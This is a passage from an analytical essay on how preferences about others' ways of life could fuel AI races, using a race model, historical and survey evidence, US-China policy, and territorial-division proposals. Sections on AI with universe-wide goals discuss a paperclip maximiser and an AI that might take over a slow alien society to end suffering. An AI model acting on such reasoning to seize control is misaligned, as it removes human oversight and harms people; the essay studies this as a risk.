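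Charity is a more expensive way to act on a preference. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires, whose wealth totals about $16 trillion, give away 6% of a notional 5% annual return, or only about 0.3% of their wealth each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse also write in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that richer people do not generally give away a larger share of what they have, and that within rich countries they may give a smaller share.

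But charity is also an imperfect measure. It includes gifts like a new gymnasium for the donor's old school, and it leaves out money spent on winning elections or buying newspapers, which may do more to change how other people live. A billionaire may also plan to give away most of his money in his will.

On balance, wealth seems to increase the amount people spend on these preferences without much increasing the share. This roughly matches the logarithmic formula, although the answers about the Alaskan coast showed a smaller increase than it predicts. The effect is much weaker than MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula would predict if altruistic wants were linear. But all these studies compare richer and poorer people living at the same time. Advanced AI might make everyone richer at once, perhaps by a factor of a thousand, which has never happened before.

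### What Britain paid

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, a 1999 article by Kaufmann and Pape, calls Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported across the Atlantic. British colonies, which depended on slave labour, produced more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless abolished the British slave trade in 1806 and 1807, and in 1833 decided to free the slaves in British colonies. Until 1867, Britain also bribed, pressed and sometimes forced other countries to stop trading in slaves.

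About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease. It contributed to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and a short war with Brazil in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it also cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income every year for sixty years. By comparison, between 1975 and 1996 rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their national product in aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods. Their estimate consists of the following losses:

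| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |

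These figures add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the 0.17% for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have left out of the total to avoid counting some trade twice.

The table also shows that very little of the money went on the patrols, treaties and courts aimed at other countries, which cost 0.05% of national income. Most of the cost came from Britain giving up its own slave trade and slave labour while its rivals kept theirs. A Briton could want this because he thought his own country should not profit from slavery, whatever other countries did. But the patrols, treaties and courts account for most of the deaths and the risk of war, so the money spent on them understates how much Britain risked.

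Kaufmann and Pape reject the cynical explanation that Britain wanted to deprive its competitors of cheap labour. They argue that by the late 1830s, when British pressure on other countries became heavy, a shortage of slaves would mainly have made sugar and other tropical goods more expensive for British consumers. Members of Parliament also tried several times to end the patrols because of the expense. Gwee and Tan studied the votes and found that ideology was the main reason for supporting the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

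But the ideology combined concern for Africans with a wish to rid English society of corruption. The core of the movement was middle-class Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw the slave trade as part of that corruption. They were also lucky that, at several points, a major political faction needed their support and adopted their cause to get it. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never strong enough to make a country accept such costs. If they are right, even this campaign depended heavily on a preference about how people lived at home.

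If Britain cared just enough to pay 1.78% of its income, θ would be about 0.018 on the logarithmic formula. A party with that preference should put a thousandfold expansion at risk only if its chance of losing the fight were below about 0.3%. The true θ could be higher, because Britain may have been willing to pay much more than it did. It could also be lower, because voters were never billed for the full 1.78%, and much of the cost was profit that merchants never made, which few people would have noticed.

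Kaufmann and Pape chose the case because it was extreme, and they stress that states almost never do anything comparable. It shows that a powerful country can pursue a costly external preference for sixty years, but it isn't evidence that most powerful countries would.

### People who are not yet born

A universe-wide preference must also cover people who will live long after its holder has died. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, asked 499 Americans how much moral concern they felt for each of the next fifty 25-year generations. On average, concern fell to zero after about 28 generations, or 700 years. They also thought society should consider about 17 generations when making decisions, and elected officials about 16. A separate group of the same size guessed that the average American's concern would fall to zero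 after 21 generations, so people underestimated how much others cared.

The answers averaged 28 generations, but people were deeply divided. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was about 21 generations. With that average and a scale from 0 to 50, it could not have been much above 25 even if everyone had chosen either 0 or 50. Many people must therefore have cared about only the next few generations, while many others still cared about the fiftieth, where the scale stopped, and some of them might have cared about every generation after that.

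Another set of surveys suggests how large this second group is. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues found that about a fifth of 3,876 Americans cared a great deal about future people and cared no less about those in the more distant future. If anyone holds universe-wide preferences, it is probably people like these.

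These numbers are also uncertain. When asked how many generations society should keep in mind, people in one survey said about 11 on average, compared with 17 for nearly the same question in the other. In one study, some participants imagined picking up broken glass on a hiking trail so that nobody would get hurt, and then wrote about arguments that future people matter. Participants who had not done the exercise were substantially concerned about people up to about 250 years ahead, compared with about 1,000 years for those who had. Since a single session can change this view so much, probably not many people would fight for it.

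People also show less concern for one group when they have to weigh it against concern for another. In another study, participants divided 100 points of moral concern between the present generation and all future ones, and they gave more than half to the present generation. They were dividing only points, and might have given future generations even less if their own money had been at stake.

Many people support political action, but expressing that support also requires little of them. *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future* (Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies with 6,464 participants, in which both Democrats and Republicans widely supported institutions to represent and protect future generations. Few governments have created any. One explanation the researchers offer is that people don't realise how many others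 agree with them. Another possibility is that people like the idea but wouldn't give up much for it.

Strong concern for future people need not lead to conflict. Ruth and Leo could both want people in the year 2700 to be healthy and happy, and pay for it, while disagreeing completely about what those people should eat. These surveys measured whether future people matter to respondents, not whether respondents want them to worship, marry or eat in a particular way. The longest scale also stopped at 2,500 years, far short of the 2.5 million or so years a ship would need to reach the Andromeda galaxy at almost the speed of light.

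## Why would these preferences keep states and developers competing over AI?

Most people would give up little to change how strangers live, and doing so usually takes a lot of effort and resources. If advanced AI made such changes easy for whoever controlled it, even a mild preference could affect what that person did.

Suppose Ruth and Leo each run a company that might be the first to build an AI system far more capable than any human. Whoever controls the system may be able to shape the common state, including what everyone eats. Even if both sincerely promise to share the wealth the system creates, they have not promised to share that power, so each still wants to be first. The same reasoning applies to two governments with opposed ideas of how people should live.

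### From controlling AI to controlling the common state

Bostrom and colleagues consider the possibility that the first actor to build superintelligence would get so far ahead that the whole future would depend on how it used its lead. They claim only that extreme concentrations of power are more likely during the transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that this scenario will happen.

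Controlling what people eat takes more than an advantage over rivals. A government that bans something today needs police to enforce the ban and a public that mostly goes along with it. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated surveillance and security could let a regime survive without public support and control its citizens' behaviour in much finer detail. They also imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Ruth could use automated surveillance and security to enforce a worldwide ban on meat, or a super-persuader to get everyone to give it up without arresting anybody. She could then decide for everyone whether they eat meat, much as one country can put up Weitzman's sunshade for the whole planet.

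Bostrom and colleagues recommend a kind of insurance, in which the parties agree in advance that the winner will share the gains. Such an agreement could work because nobody knows who will build the system first, and most people value each extra dollar less than the last. But if Leo wins and keeps the agreement, Ruth will be extremely rich and still live in a world where people eat a lot of meat.

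They also want to spread power widely, and they write that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. That is surely true of Daniel. But Ruth already controls what she eats for dinner. If she cares equally about what each person eats, she would value a 10% chance of deciding for ten people as much as the certainty of deciding for one. An agreement that left everyone in charge of their own life would give Daniel what he wants but do very little to satisfy Ruth's wish.

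The first step of the argument is the easiest to doubt. If several developers reach the same capability within a few months, or if courts and parliaments keep their authority over the winner, nobody may be able to decide alone how everyone lives. This weakens Ruth's reason to race but doesn't remove it. If she thinks the winner has a one in ten chance of gaining that control, her wish about meat should influence how hard she races about a tenth as much as it would if control were certain.

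### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can get far ahead by skimping on safety when μ is small.

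Each team assigns a utility of 1 to its own success and 0 to a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

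se/μ = 1/n

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses s = 1. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). These results hold at the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.4, the risk is 37.5% for two teams (n = 2) and 75% for five (n = 5).

### Where enmity could come from

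Armstrong and colleagues take e as given. The calculation below derives it from external preferences. They did not propose this calculation, which is only an illustration with invented numbers.

Let shared abundance be worth 1 to everyone and disaster 0. A team that wins also gets its own vision of the world, which adds θ to its utility. If the rival wins, the team gets the rival's vision, which subtracts θ. Its own success is then worth 1 + θ and the rival's success 1 − θ. In the model a team's own success has to be worth 1, so both numbers must be divided by 1 + θ. Enmity is the difference between them:

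e = 1 − (1 − θ)/(1 + θ) = 2θ/(1 + θ)

The table gives the results for two teams with μ = 0.5 that know nobody's capability.

| θ | Enmity, e | Safety, s | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 or less | 0.25 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

If θ is above 1, a team would rather have a disaster than lose. Armstrong and colleagues mention this kind of enmity but don't include it in their model.

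In the earlier formula, θ was the distance between a world that eats meat and one that does not. Here that distance is 2θ, so Ruth's θ is 0.25 instead of 0.5. Britain's sacrifice over the slave trade implied a θ of about 0.018 on the old scale, or 0.009 on this one, which gives an enmity of about 0.018. Two teams that cared this little would take every precaution unless μ were below about 0.036.

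This reassuring result depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for two teams with μ = 0.5:

| What the teams know | Ruth's enmity (0.4) | Britain's enmity (0.018) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only their own | 76% | 67% |
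| Everyone's | 59% | 4% |

The 67% is surprisingly high because, when each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions, which brings their scores down towards those of weaker teams. If enmity is low, the scores are so close together that a team can overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety very slightly. With no enmity, a team would have no reason to make even that cut, so the high figure may be an oddity of the model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that weak preferences are harmless.

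### What abundance does to enmity

So far shared abundance has been worth exactly 1. If it is worth A instead, the formula becomes

e = 2θ/(A + θ)

so enmity falls as A rises. This is Drexler's argument in another form, since a team with more to lose takes fewer risks. How far enmity falls depends on whether people keep finding uses for more wealth.

Suppose Ruth has θ = 0.25 and a disaster would leave her exactly as rich as she is now. The next table compares the two curves from the earlier discussion of abundance, the logarithm and the flatter curve on which someone starting with $100,000 can never gain more than 1. The risks are again for two teams with μ = 0.5 that know neither their own capability nor each other's.

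| Growth in each side's wealth | Enmity and risk, logarithm | Enmity and risk, flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.53, 53% | 0.67, 62.5% |
| 10 times | 0.20, 0% | 0.43, 42.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.07, 0% | 0.40, 37.5% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.04, 0% | 0.40, 37.5% |

With the logarithmic curve, a tenfold expansion is enough to make both teams careful. But with the flatter curve, enmity stops falling at about 0.4, because Ruth soon has nearly everything she wants for herself and further growth gives her no additional reason to be careful.

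A disaster that killed everyone would be much worse than staying as rich as today, so A would include the value of staying alive, and enmity would be lower. But Ruth might count human extinction as getting her wish, because nobody would be left to eat meat. Disaster would then be worth θ to her instead of 0, and with A = 1, her enmity would be 2θ, or 0.5 instead of 0.4. Most people with wishes like hers would presumably find this a grotesque way to get them.

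The illustration also assumes that the two visions are exact opposites, that both sides care equally, and that the winner gets its whole vision while sharing the wealth equally. If the winner kept most of the wealth, greed would add to enmity. If the visions overlapped, as most real rivals' visions do, enmity would be lower.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. More trust will not make Ruth and Leo less opposed, because each already understands what the other wants. Sharing technology makes both richer, which helps only while they still want more for themselves. If they merge their companies, nobody has to cut corners to win a race, but they still have to decide what the merged company's AI will do about meat. Agreeing on aims would remove the cause of the enmity, but they have so far failed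 to agree.

### What the two governments want

A government's closest equivalent to a personal preference is a wish about its own country, such as wanting its people to be rich and safe. Its external preferences are about how people in other countries live.

Many American statements about AI are mainly of the first kind. In January 2025, President Trump made it official policy to maintain the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025). On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, his administration promises a golden age "for the American people".

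The US administration set out wider ambitions in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July. It wanted America to have leading open models (ones anyone can download and modify) "founded on American values", and observed that such models could become global standards. It planned to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also complained that some international codes of conduct promoted "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, and told its diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence" in the bodies that write them.

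Three days later, China presented its own plan, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It describes AI as an "international public good" and calls for respect for national sovereignty, with the United Nations as the main channel for agreeing on rules. It also aims to preserve the diversity of human civilisation and to help poorer countries develop AI to suit their own conditions. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in Oman Observer's *AI development can't be a solo performance by a single country*.

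Countries could still come into conflict under China's vision, in which each country may live in its own way, because sovereignty protects governments, and a government can use it to decide what its citizens may read. Someone who wants people everywhere to be able to speak freely will object to that, just as someone who wants everyone to choose their own way of life objects to the missionary. China also has a selfish reason to oppose domination by one country, since the United States is the country most likely to dominate.

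The companies' aims are harder to separate from their governments'. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on Xi's speech, notes that American AI laboratories had again been stressing the risks of China's rise. A laboratory may sincerely fear a world shaped by Chinese AI and also know that this fear is a good argument for letting the laboratory build faster. The US government wants developers to build freedom of speech and American values into their systems "from the ground up", according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. An American company that wins may therefore spread a vision that is partly the government's.

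### Other reasons to race

Governments would have reasons to race even if they did not care how foreigners lived. The most obvious is fear of attack. PYMNTS quoted Trump calling technological dominance "a national security imperative" in a US federal government plan. In that plan, the government also proposed keeping advanced chips from its adversaries and checking foreign AI systems for hidden back doors. A government afraid of attack would do both, whatever it thought about other people's ways of life.

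Profit explains the plan to export complete packages of American hardware, models and software to friendly countries. It probably also best explains why two American developers compete, since their ideas of a good world may be almost the same. But it does not explain why the US government stops American companies from selling their best chips to willing buyers in China.

Prestige is another motive for competing. Asia Times quotes the opening of the American plan, which compares the AI race to the space race. People who want prestige want rank, and being first gives them that. Landing on the Moon first did so without requiring anyone on Earth to live differently.

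None of these motives easily explains why the US government should care whose values an AI model reflects when a firm in a third country uses it. An external preference would explain it directly. But a government might also think that countries with similar values make safer allies and better customers, or might talk about values simply because voters like it. Governments also give up very little by making such statements, as did people who answered the surveys about strangers and future generations. The public record fits a race driven mainly by security and money, with external preferences adding to the hostility by an unknown amount.

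Fear is also hard to separate from external preferences, because one side's nosiness gives the other side something to fear. Suppose Daniel, who does not care what anyone else eats, is racing against Ruth. If she wins, he gets his share of the wealth but can no longer eat steak. If that lowers his utility by 0.4, his enmity is 0.4, the same as Ruth's towards Leo, even though he has no external preferences. Similarly, two governments that each wanted only to be left alone could race if each believed that the other meant to change how everyone lives.

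A guarantee of non-interference would show whether fear is driving the race. If Ruth could prove to Daniel that she would never interfere with his dinner, he would have no reason to race, but giving up the power to interfere would defeat her purpose. If the United States and China had such a guarantee from each other and still raced just as hard, fear would be a poor explanation. They have never had one, so nobody has been able to test this.

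### Wishes that both governments share

The two governments also want some of the same things. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

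The wish for AI to always remain under human control is an external preference about what other countries build. Taken literally, it applies everywhere and forever. But hardly any government wants the opposite, so this preference need not cause conflict.

It may not stop the race, though. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team already agrees that a disaster would be terrible, but they cut corners anyway. Human control also doesn't settle which humans are in control. If Leo won and used his AI to keep the whole world eating meat, the AI would be under human control, but Ruth would still have lost.

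A shared fear of disaster does give rivals a reason to make a pact. Suppose Ruth and Leo, with enmity of 0.4 and μ = 0.5, both promise to take every precaution. Each can then expect a utility of 0.8, compared with 0.5 if they race. Secretly breaking the promise would gain the cheater less than 0.01, so even a small chance of being caught and punished might deter them. The race does so much damage because each small cut in precautions provokes another.

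With enmity of 1, the pact is worth 0.5 to each side and racing is worth only 0.125, so bitter enemies need the pact at least as much. But cheating is also much more tempting, because it can add about 0.16. Strong external preferences therefore make a pact harder to keep, even when both sides would be far better off with it.

The United States and China do not yet have a pact of this kind. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

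### AI systems with goals for the whole universe

The same argument applies to an AI system with its own goals. In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the danger from AI as the old problem of "agents with different values competing for power". He suggests telling the same story with humans in place of the machines.

Carlsmith imagines a sect whose members love making paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and never cheat anyone, and they slowly become the richest and most powerful group on Earth. Everyone else keeps a secure home with plenty of space, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. The sect's preference is personal, since its members want only to make paperclips with what they own, but Carlsmith thinks this future would be a catastrophic waste. So his own preference is external and extends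 to distant galaxies, even though his essay defends tolerance.

He does not think it would justify a war. He compares competition with the sect to two countries racing to settle empty land, and contrasts this with defending a country against invaders. He argues that if people may use violence over every difference in values, the result will be constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values.

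The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI, is much more dangerous than the sect. It wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, so it has a use for everyone else's land and even their bodies. Humans might offer it a thousandth of all resources to leave the rest alone. If its utility is linear and it would otherwise get everything, the offer is worth a thousandth of victory, so its enmity is 0.999. The same offer could almost completely satisfy an AI that wanted only to keep running and have interesting problems to work on.

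An AI that shared Ruth's wish about meat, and wanted nothing else, would be even harder to buy off. Ruth at least enjoys being rich. The AI would have no personal wants for abundance to satisfy, so A would be 0 and the formula would give

e = 2θ/(0 + θ) = 2

θ cancels out, so the result is the same however weak the wish is. Such a system would prefer a disaster to losing only because it had no other preferences.

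A well-meaning developer might create a system like this by training it to care about suffering wherever it occurs. Carlsmith recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine waking up inside a computer that belongs to very slow aliens. The aliens have something like factory farming, and Fridman is fast and clever enough to take over their society. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky chose aliens who cause suffering, not ones who merely waste their resources. Carlsmith agrees that preventing suffering can justify crossing boundaries that people should otherwise respect. Ruth would use this argument to justify interfering with Leo's farm, and an AI trained to share her concern might do the same.

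Carlsmith answers that powerful agents, human or artificial, should give some weight to what others want simply because they want it. This is an external preference, but a kind one, and in the formula it works much like a personal want. An AI that cared about Leo getting some of what he wants would value a peaceful world where people still ate meat, so A would no longer be 0. This matters most once an AI is too powerful for humans to restrain, because only its own respect for people's boundaries would then protect them.

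## Would giving each vision its own territory settle the matter?

If Ruth and Leo cannot agree on what everyone should eat, perhaps each should take part of the universe and leave the rest alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people have ordinary moral views and a small group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible to exist. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians settle every other galaxy that ships can reach. Each group gets very nearly the best future it can imagine, since most people would have little use for a second galaxy and the utilitarians would hardly miss one. The groups could trade claims to the galaxies early, before anyone has visited them.

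*The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason to expect such deals to work. The universe is big, and people's "amoral" preferences tend to concern their own lives, not how matter is arranged everywhere else. This is true of Daniel, but Ruth's preference is moral.

### Layers around the Earth

*Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 online essay, works out a division of this kind in detail. Mundane values, such as raising children or being admired by friends, need only modest resources and mostly concern the near future. Exotic values, such as maximizing total well-being, can always be advanced further with more resources, apply equally to all times, and can be satisfied as well by a computer simulation as by the physical thing. Mundane values would therefore get the Earth and its neighbourhood, and exotic values would get the distant galaxies.

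In the innermost layer, people still drive to work and go to parties at the weekend, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people live for centuries, have mechanical bodies or live inside computers. The outermost layers might contain vast numbers of tiny euphoric minds, or matter arranged to suit ideals that nobody alive today would understand.

The author thinks this outcome is desirable but unlikely, and gives rough odds for four premises:

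| Premise | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care most about them | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have similar influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. The first premise is the most likely because a market, a negotiation, a war or even a dictator with both kinds of value might produce the same division. The others could fail in many ways. One value might dominate from the start, or a paperclip maximiser might compete for the stars. People might tell their AI systems to make them as much money as possible, and so end up wanting distant galaxies after all. People who want rank might want them too, although the author expects them to compete for scarce land near the Earth, just as people today show off with expensive possessions rather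 than heavy ones.

Even if all four premises hold, people near the Earth might still object to what others do in the distant galaxies.

### Islands with a way out

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a similar arrangement on Earth, in which a wizard reveals a huge, empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found an island that allows only wholesome films, libertarians found one with no business regulations, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Each island can be as strict as it likes with its own members.

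A central government called UniGov keeps the islands from harming one another. All of them pay for its army, which stops invasions and serious pollution. UniGov also bans unwanted broadcasts between islands and guarantees that anyone can leave their island. For example, an atheist lesbian born on a conservative Christian island can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free flight to an island she likes better. Since children may not know they can leave, UniGov regulates child-rearing and sends every child a teacher who describes the other islands.

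The right of exit deals with one important kind of external preference. Someone who dislikes strict religious communities because their members are trapped has much less to object to once they can leave. But the right doesn't help Ruth, because the cattle on Leo's island cannot go to an embassy to ask to leave. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their Forethought essay that designers could also create digital minds that never complain about servitude. Such minds would presumably never ask to leave either.

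Alexander doubts that exit would achieve much today. Americans can move to another state or apply to live in Canada, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, friends and jobs where they are. *Exit Voice and Empire* (2014) adds that when one society is far more successful than the rest, a dissatisfied group often gains more by changing it slightly than by building its own from scratch. Shared roads, laws and measurements are worth a lot. So people who don't care how strangers live may still prefer a political fight at home to a territory of their own.

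People also sometimes object when a group tries to leave. Alexander quotes a Reuters commentary that attacked plans for libertarian settlements at sea as a "very un-American, sinister vision", although the settlers meant to live far from everyone else. He also describes a Canadian province's attempt to deny accreditation to a conservative Christian law school that nobody had to attend. That objection may not have been purely nosy, since the school's graduates would practise law among the general public. But both cases suggest that separation alone does not always end a quarrel over how people should live.

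### The price of a border

A footnote in *Stratified Utopia* illustrates the gains from dividing territory with two regions, one near and one far. Suppose Daniel values the near region at 100 and the far region at 1, and Nadia, a utilitarian, values them the other way round. If Nadia's share of the near region is x and her share of the far region is y, their utilities are

Daniel: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

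Nadia: x + 100y

If Daniel and Nadia split both regions equally, each gets 50.5. If Daniel takes all of the near region and Nadia takes all of the far one, each gets 100. Starting from an equal split, Nash bargaining leads to this complete separation.

Daniel's formula depends only on what he owns. The extension below, which is not in the essay and uses invented numbers, replaces him with Ruth and assumes that Nadia's settlers will eat meat. Ruth bears a cost, k, in proportion to how much of the far region Nadia uses:

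Ruth: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) − ky

An equal split now gives Ruth 50.5 − k/2, and complete separation gives her 100 − k. She prefers separation only if k is below 99. When k is 99, she minds Nadia settling the whole far region about as much as she values having the whole near region for herself. Going by the surveys discussed earlier, most people probably care much less than that about how strangers live.

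If k is above 99, they can still make a smaller exchange, in which Ruth gets the whole near region and Nadia gets somewhat more than half of the far one. For each percentage point of the far region that she gives up, Ruth needs more than (1 + k)/100 percentage points of the near region. Nadia will give up any amount below 100 percentage points in return. Some exchange therefore suits both as long as k is below 9,999. The table shows the Nash bargaining outcomes, starting from an equal split. Ruth gets all of the near region in every row.

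| Ruth's cost, k | Nadia's share of the far region | Ruth's gain | Nadia's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| 99 | 75% | 24.75 | 24.75 |
| 999 | 53% | 22.5 | 2.25 |
| 4,999 | 51% | 12.5 | 0.25 |

Nadia loses most of her gain long before k is high enough to prevent a deal. When k is above 9,999, the exchange reverses, and Ruth would give up part of her own home to keep Nadia out of a small part of the far region.

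Even a deal that Ruth and Nadia both welcome can leave Ruth very unhappy. When k is 999, the equal split gives her −449, and the deal raises this only to −426.5. If she owned both regions and kept Nadia out, she would have 101.

The same problem makes war more tempting at lower values of k. Suppose the winner of a war gets both regions and the fighting destroys nothing. Daniel should prefer complete separation unless his chance of losing is below about 1%, because winning would add only 1 to the 100 he already has. If Ruth's k is 40, Nash bargaining still leads to complete separation, which gives her 60. But winning would give her 101 and losing −40, so she should fight if her chance of losing is below about 29%.

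### Who can accept a border

Nozick proposed a framework of separate communities long before Alexander did, and he expected some people to reject it. *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) summarises his three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians only want their ideal community to exist, so that people who want it can join. Missionary utopians want everyone to join but will use only persuasion, and imperialistic utopians are willing to use force. The post concludes that existential and missionary utopians should support a system like Nozick's and that imperialistic ones probably won't. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* adds that imperialistic utopians live among everyone else, eat at the same restaurants and vote.

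A missionary utopian can respect a border without getting what he wants. He still wants people on the other side to change their lives, and has only agreed not to force them. In Alexander's archipelago he may not even be able to talk to them, since any island can shut out foreign ideas. If he believes their souls are at stake, he may find the border hard to respect.

Territory helps Ruth and Leo even less, because their conflict over meat remains zero-sum however they divide the galaxies. A border might still prevent a fight that would ruin them both, but it would be a truce that left the conflict unresolved.

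Ruth has little use for the land, either. An empty galaxy contains no meat eaters, so for her purposes it is as good as one full of vegetarians. She needs Leo's territory to be small. If she cares about the number of animals that people eat, settling space could make things much worse for her, because even 1% of the reachable galaxies could hold far more cattle than have ever lived on Earth.

### Keeping the regions secret

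One way to spare people distress about other regions is to keep them from finding out what happens there. *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that stop information from travelling inwards. People near the Earth would not know about the outer layers, so their own concerns would not seem trivial by comparison, and nobody from outside could change their values with arguments or offers.

This would help someone who is upset by the thought of tiny euphoric minds and would rather forget them. It would not help Ruth, any more than Nozick's experience machine did. It would also stop her from checking whether Nadia was keeping any promises about how her settlers would live.

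The people who agree to the division have to know about the outer layers, so only their descendants can be completely ignorant of them. The author worries that this would be unjust, since by most standards the descendants would have worse lives than people farther out, and proposes moving them outwards when they die, if they would approve on reflection. Someone who wants everyone to live in the truth would presumably still object. Alexander's UniGov would forbid such a firewall, because it requires every child to learn about the other islands.

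### One hill in Jerusalem

A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some people's utopias ruin other people's. One person may think wild nature is full of terrible suffering, while another thinks life in an environment managed by AI would be a kind of torture for everyone in it. The commenter thought these two could not compromise, and expected any real war over values to end with the winner taking everything.

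The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about how much of it there is, so they should care far more about billions of distant galaxies than about one planet, and could leave the Earth to people who love its forests. The author had no good answer for someone who cared only about ending all suffering on Earth, but thought such people were rare. The commenter asked for evidence of that, and pointed out that people on both sides of the argument about nature already exist, so somebody will lose.

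The author is probably right about most people, whose preferences about strangers are weak. But the reply covers only people who want the distant galaxies for a purpose of their own or would accept control of most of them, not someone near the Earth who objects to what the owners of those galaxies do. In the extended example, k measures how strongly such a person objects. A few people with a very high k could matter a great deal if one of them controlled a government or a leading AI company.

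The author thought that disputes over sacred sites were a more common problem. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Elsewhere, the essay uses sacred sites to support the proposal, because a believer who cares about Jerusalem or the Ganges has no use for a distant galaxy. But two groups that care about the same hill want the same part of the near region. Growth cannot provide a second hill with the same history, and the author accepts that neither a simulation nor a similar site elsewhere could replace the original.

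Such a dispute can arise even without external preferences. One worshipper may want only to pray in a temple on that spot, and another only to pray in the mosque that stands there now. These are personal preferences, and a thousandfold expansion would not make them compatible.

For many people the Earth is such a site. Another commenter asked whether anyone who wanted to live forever, or to have a mechanical body, would have to leave it. The author thought this was a plausible bargain, though the neighbours might not mind people who were immortal or had mechanical bodies. Another proposal would let everyone keep one traditional human body on the Earth and have millions of copies in space. That would not satisfy someone who wants to live for a thousand years in his own house and does not regard a copy as himself.

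### A short list of prohibitions

Borders would be easier to accept if a few things were forbidden everywhere. Suppose Ruth's k is 150, of which 120 comes from the fear that some of Nadia's settlers will torture people and 30 from the meat they will eat. Complete separation would give her −50, worse than the −24.5 she would get from an equal split. If Nadia agrees to ban torture throughout her galaxies, k falls to 30 and separation gives Ruth 70. Nadia wants as much happiness as possible, so she loses nothing by agreeing to the ban.

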